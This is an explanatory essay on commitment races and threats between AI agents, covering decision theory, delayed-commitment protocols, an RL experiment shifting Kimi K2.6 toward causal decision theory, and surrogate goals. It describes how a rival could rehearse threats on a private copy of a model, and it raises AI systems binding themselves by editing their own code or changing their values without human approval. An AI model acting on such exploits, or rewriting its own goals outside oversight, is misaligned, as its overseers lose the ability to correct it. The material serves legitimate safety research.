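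*Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) applies the idea to exchanges where people swap digital currencies without a central operator. It compares the people who process the swaps to popsicle vendors along a boardwalk. In the example, a buyer values a popsicle at 1 and passes the vendors in order, and each vendor passed reduces the popsicle's value to the buyer by 10%. Without commitments, the first vendor can charge only 0.1, because the second would undercut any higher price, and the buyer keeps 0.9.

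Now suppose the first vendor commits to undercutting any vendor who charges less than the full 1. The others can't win the customer by cutting their prices, so they all charge 1. The buyer can't do better elsewhere and pays the first vendor the full value. The other vendors earn nothing whether or not they comply, so the first vendor might have to share some of its earnings to make sure they do.

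This is a theoretical result. Landis and Schwartzbach don't think anyone could put it into practice today, partly because most blockchains support only limited instructions. They worry that people would have a strong incentive to do so if the technology improved.

Some rules are safer than others. The paper with the submarines compares two escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a trade is complete. One has the same outcomes whether or not people can make such commitments. In the other, a seller could use a commitment to make a buyer dispute the delivery of something that had arrived, and lose a deposit. A designer can efficiently check whether commitments would change the outcome of a game between two players who see every move, but in general the calculation is intractable.

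### Is there time to think?

An agent that commits early may commit to the wrong thing. Suppose the only seller of a used car values it at $5,000, and the buyer is equally likely to value it at $8,000 or $6,000. If she commits to a price of $7,700 now, she gains $2,700 half the time, or $1,350 on average. If she waits until she knows the buyer's value and then commits, she can ask for $7,700 or $5,700 accordingly and gain $1,700 on average. The risk is that the buyer will meanwhile commit to paying no more than $5,300, which leaves her a gain of $300. She should wait if the chance of this is below 25%.

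Kokotajlo accepts that agents will weigh the value of learning against the value of being first, but he argues that the race makes them commit sooner than would be best for them as a group. When he first learned about updateless decision theory, he resolved to follow it from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. An AI system that can edit its own code could bind itself, and Kokotajlo wouldn't count on a system rash enough to do so being too foolish to cause much harm.

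The incentive to commit first also depends on others giving in. If most drivers refused to swerve for people who had thrown out their steering wheels, and everyone knew it, fewer people would throw them out.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that there is no need to hurry. An agent can think as long as it likes, provided it commits before it looks at the other side's commitment, so it sets the only important deadline itself. Since neither side can see the other's commitment in advance, neither can gain by making an extreme one.

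The two sides might still claim too much between them, so the post proposes a rule to limit the damage. Suppose each claims 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus a further 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%. The further penalty discourages greed. Without it, someone could claim 70% in the hope of meeting a person who asked for only 30%, and would still get 49% if that failed.

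The rule works well only when the claims add up to little more than the whole pie. If each side claimed 60%, both would end up with 20%, and if each claimed two-thirds, they would destroy the whole pie.

The post's author expects very intelligent agents to guess each other's claims accurately. He later gave up the broader argument because of rivals who commit without considering how others will respond. He had also become less sure that an agent could avoid accidentally imagining its rival accurately, which would amount to looking before it committed.

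In a more modest version, a system postpones thinking about particular rivals until it has settled on a good general way of bargaining. This gives it time to think without making it a follower. But a rival could do the same and settle on a greedier way of bargaining.

### Making commitments wait

Another proposal is to delay when commitments take effect. Suppose Ada and Ben make their commitments through a system that records the time of each one and makes it binding only after a minute. Until then, either can withdraw their own commitment.

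Suppose Ada commits to going straight, and Ben does the same a second later, before he has heard about her commitment. Normally they would crash. Under the protocol, each submits a sealed final decision before their minute is up. Ben committed later, so his decision can depend on Ada's, but hers can't depend on his. He can therefore instruct the system to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers. This gets him −1 instead of −10 if she keeps it, and +1 if she doesn't. Ada expects him to do this, so she keeps hers and gets +1.

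The decisions must be sealed because the drivers would otherwise race to announce that they wouldn't withdraw. To discourage private announcements, anyone who learns a final decision early can cancel the commitment. If Ada told Ben that she would keep hers, he would cancel it.

If both drivers always commit and each is equally likely to be first, each averages 0. This is better than the −0.2 they would get in a single race or the −0.1 they would get if neither could commit. But being first is still worth 2 more than being second, so drivers would compete to be fast. The protocol also doesn't help a causal reasoner whose rivals are always faster, because that reasoner would swerve every time.

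Ben could also refuse to withdraw in order to build a reputation for ruthlessness. Ada might get around the secrecy by having a trusted third party submit her decision and vouch for it. Most importantly, the protocol fails if people can easily bind themselves outside it. It would need a network or an international body that nearly everyone used, and participants might have to penalise those who made commitments elsewhere. People would agree to such a system more easily before anyone knew who would usually be first, because those with an advantage would have little reason to give it up.

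## How much would this weakness cost powerful AI systems?

A powerful AI system that reasons causally would lose a lot to committed threats if five things were true at once. Its rivals would have to be strong enough to hurt it badly, be able to make commitments it can check, and know how it decides. A single threat would have to matter more to it than its reputation, and outside authorities would have to be too weak to punish threateners.

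### When the losses would be large

This weakness would matter little to a system without serious rivals, such as a first very capable system that kept all others from catching up, because nobody could threaten it. But a rival doesn't have to be as capable as the system it threatens. The researcher with the virus needed only one way to harm the trading system more than meeting his demand would.

Commitments are probably easier for software than for people. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo says that an AI system could commit itself to punishing an offence forever by changing its code, whereas people can rarely make themselves resolve to do something for life. He also expects others to find such commitments easier to believe. They would still have to check that the code they have read is the code that controls the system. But a causal reasoner doesn't need proof to give in. With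 the usual figures, it pays once it thinks the chance of the damage is above 10%. If the damage were 10,000 instead of 100, a chance just above 0.1% would be enough.

It is also easier to find out how an AI system makes decisions than how a person does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) notes that other agents can copy or inspect a system's source code or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. AI systems might therefore often face situations like those in the thought experiments. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2024) likewise expect AI agents to be predictable in ways that traditional agents are not, though they look for ways to use this to benefit everyone.

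A rival with a copy of an AI system can threaten the copy to see whether it pays, without understanding how the system works. With the usual figures, a threat is worth making if the target pays more than a third of the time. A system that paid exactly a third of the time would have only a 1 in 27 chance of paying in three trials out of three, so three payments in a row are fairly good evidence that a real threat would be profitable.

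DiGiovanni thinks people overstate how often real life resembles Newcomb's problem. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he gives the example of a poker player whose face might reveal his strategy. The player can learn to control his expression, and a causal reasoner would do so too. This reply works if rivals watch the system as it is now, but not if they study an old copy, as in Retro Blackmail.

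Kokotajlo suggests that reputation might do less to stop AI systems from giving in to threats than it does to stop people. Threats against AI systems could be more devastating, and a system may not believe that it lives among powerful agents who will bully it if it shows weakness. He adds that some AI threateners may be harder to retaliate against than human ones.

Large demands also weaken outside enforcement. If the police catch more than a quarter of threateners, a penalty of 40 deters a demand for 10, even when the target is certain to pay. But a causal reasoner would also pay 99, and a threatener that keeps the 99 ends up 59 ahead even if the police always catch it.

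Few of these conditions hold today for an AI agent that negotiates for a restaurant, for example. The sums are small, the law applies, and the owner can overrule the agent. The conditions become more likely as people give such systems more money and more authority to make binding decisions. They are also likely to occur together. For example, competition between countries could produce several powerful systems that no court can control. Multiplying the small probabilities of the five conditions would therefore understate the risk.

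### Many copies with one reputation

Reputation could also give an AI system more reason to refuse than a person has, because a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model. With the usual figures, a refusal is worthwhile only if it prevents more than nine later threats, so a person who expects only five more should pay. But if 10,000 copies of a model each expect one threat, a refusal by one copy has to prevent only ten of the 9,999 threats to the others.

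This requires the copies to care about one another's losses. If each copy works for a different customer and cares only about that customer, it will pay, because the benefits of refusing would go to other people's customers. The developer could train all the copies to refuse, and customers as a group might welcome this, but each customer would still prefer their own copy to pay.

A shared reputation can also hurt the copies, because if one of them gives in, threateners learn what all of them would do. A rival can buy access to a single copy and rehearse the threat on it in private. Reputation also doesn't protect them from a threat to destroy every copy at once.

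### What present models say and do

This weakness matters only if powerful systems reason causally, and current models' answers don't generally describe their reasoning that way. DTBench, a set of test questions that Oesterheld and others published in 2024, includes 130 questions about attitudes. Its scoring shows whether each answer agrees with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, reports an experiment that used these questions. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In one, two market stalls run by copies of the same model each decide whether to hold their prices or cut them. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both cut. If only one cuts, it gets 2 and the other loses 1.

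The model answered each prompt 16 times, and the researchers graded each answer by how well it would do on average against the other 15. Suppose that eight of the 16 answers cooperate:

- A cooperating answer meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, and averages −0.07.
- A defecting answer meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, and averages 1.07.
- The average for the whole group is 0.5.

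Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. It therefore favours defection whatever the mix of answers, even though a group that always cooperated would average 1, compared with 0 for one that always defected.

This narrow training changed Kimi's answers to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, based on 1,000 samples. On DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. The researchers think companies are very unlikely to train models on exactly this game. They expect that similar effects in ordinary multi-agent training may be weaker, and that developers might easily override them.

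DTBench scores are weak evidence of how a model would respond to threats, because an evidential reasoner that has read a blackmail letter pays just as a causal one does. The response depends more on whether the model follows a policy-based theory. When asked an open question about which theory is correct, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory all 100 times. Most of Kimi's answers that didn't favour CDT favoured theories in the same family as functional decision theory. If these models acted on their stated views, they would refuse to pay a blackmailer who could accurately predict their response.

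But models may not act on their stated views. Before training, Kimi's cooperation rate varied between prompts that described similar dilemmas. In a sample from early in training, it first concluded that it should slash its prices, then reversed that conclusion and continued to argue both sides before deciding to hold them.

Its stated views also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. Yet when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no all 20 times, both before and after training. Models several years older than Kimi K2.6 were also inconsistent when given the pointless threats described earlier.

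### Would capable systems correct themselves?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to commitments, and that very intelligent agents would find something better. *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a discussion by someone who disagrees with him, reports that Yudkowsky considers this outcome very likely for updateless superintelligences in a world like ours. Mikhail Samin, who has written about how to give in to threats without encouraging them, also expects smart agents with a logical decision theory to solve the problem without a special bargaining technique.

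DiGiovanni replies that a system may face high-stakes bargaining long before it is that intelligent. It could be very good at science or engineering, and even at cooperating when everyone wants the same outcome, without being good at situations where each side gains by committing first. Human developers might also make bad decisions about commitments and build them into early systems. He doubts that there is a single correct decision theory that all capable systems would agree on, at least in time for the decisions that matter.

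The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni works, cites work by Cooper and others for the related claim that attitudes to decision theory don't correct themselves. One reason to believe this is that a decision theory also determines what counts as a mistake. A causal reasoner that has paid 10 to avoid losing 100 concludes that it chose correctly. It may regret not having bound itself earlier, but it has no reason to give up CDT.

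Yudkowsky agrees on this point. His example resembles Retro Blackmail but uses the ultimatum game. A policy-based responder could insist on $9.99 of the $10 from a causal proposer and from any successor the proposer builds. The proposer would expect this whatever it built, so it would see no benefit in building a stubborn successor. Yudkowsky and DiGiovanni therefore disagree less about causal systems than about whether powerful systems will be causal and how well non-causal ones will bargain.

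Yudkowsky's argument faces two objections. First, the responder has to know the successor's history. A successor that hid its origins, or convinced the responder that it had always been policy-based, might get a fair offer. Second, it is unclear which agents would count as successors. If a causal reasoner's influence on an agent were enough, the responder might have to treat nearly everyone as a successor, including policy-based systems whose human designers were causal reasoners.

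A more general argument for optimism is that capable systems are unlikely to be exploitable, because being exploitable makes it harder to act competently. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales rejects an argument from this claim to the conclusion that sophisticated systems will maximise expected utility. Even if that conclusion were true, it wouldn't help here, because a causal reasoner that pays a blackmailer is already maximising expected utility by its own calculation.

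A very capable system can also have a weakness that ordinary experience would seldom expose. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) judges decision theories by whether an agent would want to commit to them in advance, and finds that CDT and EDT fail this test only in "niche cases". However, a rival could deliberately create one of those cases.

Kokotajlo's view lies in between. He expects that powerful AI systems would most likely talk, squabble and eventually agree on norms, and do so better than people. They may also pick up defences against exploitation during training, much as people have learned to resent bullies. But people also pay ransoms, and a system that learns from people might learn to do the same. He still considers the problem one of his main priorities.

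### Training a system to refuse

Developers who don't want to rely on self-correction could train a system to refuse threats. This is probably the most direct remedy, and it works well if few threateners would commit to their threats anyway. But the system has to recognise threats, and Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, considers it quite difficult to distinguish them from trade that benefits both sides. A system that refused too often would turn down good deals and ignore fair warnings.

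Refusal can also provoke the threatener. Baumann points out that if a system's design makes threats less profitable, threateners have a reason to punish the design itself to deter others from copying it. They would target something the system or its makers really care about.

The greatest danger is a clash between two stubborn systems. Suppose two developers each train their system to insist on 60% of some resource, and both systems commit before either can check on the other. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains why the systems might not avoid this by promising to withdraw if their demands turn out to be incompatible. A system known to withdraw invites the other side to demand more, so each may prefer a commitment without exceptions.

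A causal system would have given in in this case and taken 40%. Its owner would have received 10 percentage points less than an even split, while the clash might leave both sides with nothing. It is therefore safer to train systems to refuse only clearly unfair demands, and to give in some of the time when the two sides' ideas of fairness differ slightly.

### Keeping the procedure private

A developer could also hide how its system makes decisions. With the usual figures, this helps a causal system only if more than two-thirds of systems would refuse threats, because then a threatener that can't tell the systems apart threatens none of them.

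The behaviour of a widely used system is also hard to hide. Researchers asked Kimi the same question 1,000 times, and a threatener could test a system's response to threats in the same way. Secrecy also rules out useful agreements between programs that read each other's code.

### Giving threateners something harmless to threaten

Surrogate goals make failed threats less destructive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named them in a blog post in 2017.

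In Baumann's example, Alice fears death threats, so she changes her goals to care more about preventing the creation of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about avoiding death. Someone who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere. She responds as she would have to the death threat, but if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she survives.

The table applies this to the usual figures, assuming that the new threat costs the threatener just as much to carry out.

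| How often the target pays | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss, no surrogate goal | Target's average loss, surrogate goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 37 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 55 | 5 |

The last column counts only the payments, because the target's original goals don't suffer when a threatener makes a sphere. The threatener earns as much as before, so it has no reason to object. Surrogate goals help only a system that sometimes refuses to pay, so they are mainly useful alongside training for refusal. Baumann suggests introducing the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for the system's later stubbornness falls on that goal.

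The new threat has to be about as attractive to threateners as the old one. If making a sphere cost the threatener only 1 instead of 5, threats would be worthwhile against targets that pay as little as 9% of the time, instead of a third. Sphere threats could also be more attractive because death threats are illegal and threats to make platinum spheres may not be. But if the sphere were too expensive, threateners would go back to threatening Alice's life.

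They also have to believe that she cares about the sphere. Once she does care about it, she has a reason to keep that secret, since people who know can use it against her. Baumann suggests that developers could give an AI system its surrogate goal from the start, and that threateners might check for the goal by simulating the system.

Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, objected that the modified agent would want to change its goals again. Alice now cares about the sphere, so she could protect it with another surrogate goal, or stop caring about it to avoid threats. Baumann replies that she could also come to value keeping her new goals, although he admits it isn't clear how to build this in.

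### An improvement that can backfire

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement makes the fight less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems, A and B, negotiating over which values to give a successor. A demands 50% of the influence and B demands 80%. If they can't agree, B will set off a doomsday device. Both would be better off if they kept their demands but agreed to fight without the device if those demands clashed.

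Suppose each system would lose 100 because of the device, and an ordinary fight would be worth 20 to each on average. Suppose also that A has a 70% chance of giving in to a demand for 80 and a 30% chance of fighting.

| B's demand and the kind of fight | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| 50, which A accepts | 50 | 50 |
| 80, with the device | −16 | 26 |
| 80, without the device | 20 | 62 |

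If B would demand 80 either way, giving up the device is worth 36 to each of them. But with the device in place, B does better to demand 50, because the risk of disaster is too great. Without it, the worst outcome is an ordinary fight, so B does better to demand 80, and A's average falls from 50 to 20. If A foresees this, it will refuse to join the scheme.

The agreement is safe only if B's demand doesn't depend on it. The Center is studying two versions of this condition. In one, a system's demand must not depend on whether the other side takes part. In the other, it must not depend on whether the system expects the other side to take part. Neither is easy to verify.

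*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. One of these is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions, such as setting off the device. This promise would prevent the worst outcome, but it wouldn't stop B from raising its demand.

The Center thinks that capable systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements on their own, but it worries that people or early systems might accidentally rule them out. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If a war then left nobody alive to approve the change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests making an exception for surrogate goals when it is impossible to consult a human. Surrogate goals may also only work if a system adopts them before making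 other commitments.

The Center on Long-Term Risk has found, only through informal use, that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, it has begun testing whether models are willing to make commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, but very limited capacity is slowing progress.

DiGiovanni's minimum proposal is simpler. Developers could instruct a system to be cautious about difficult questions of decision theory when it may have to act without consulting people. The people it consults would also need to understand these problems. A system that follows this advice would avoid some reckless commitments, but a rival that has already committed itself may not give it time to consult anyone.
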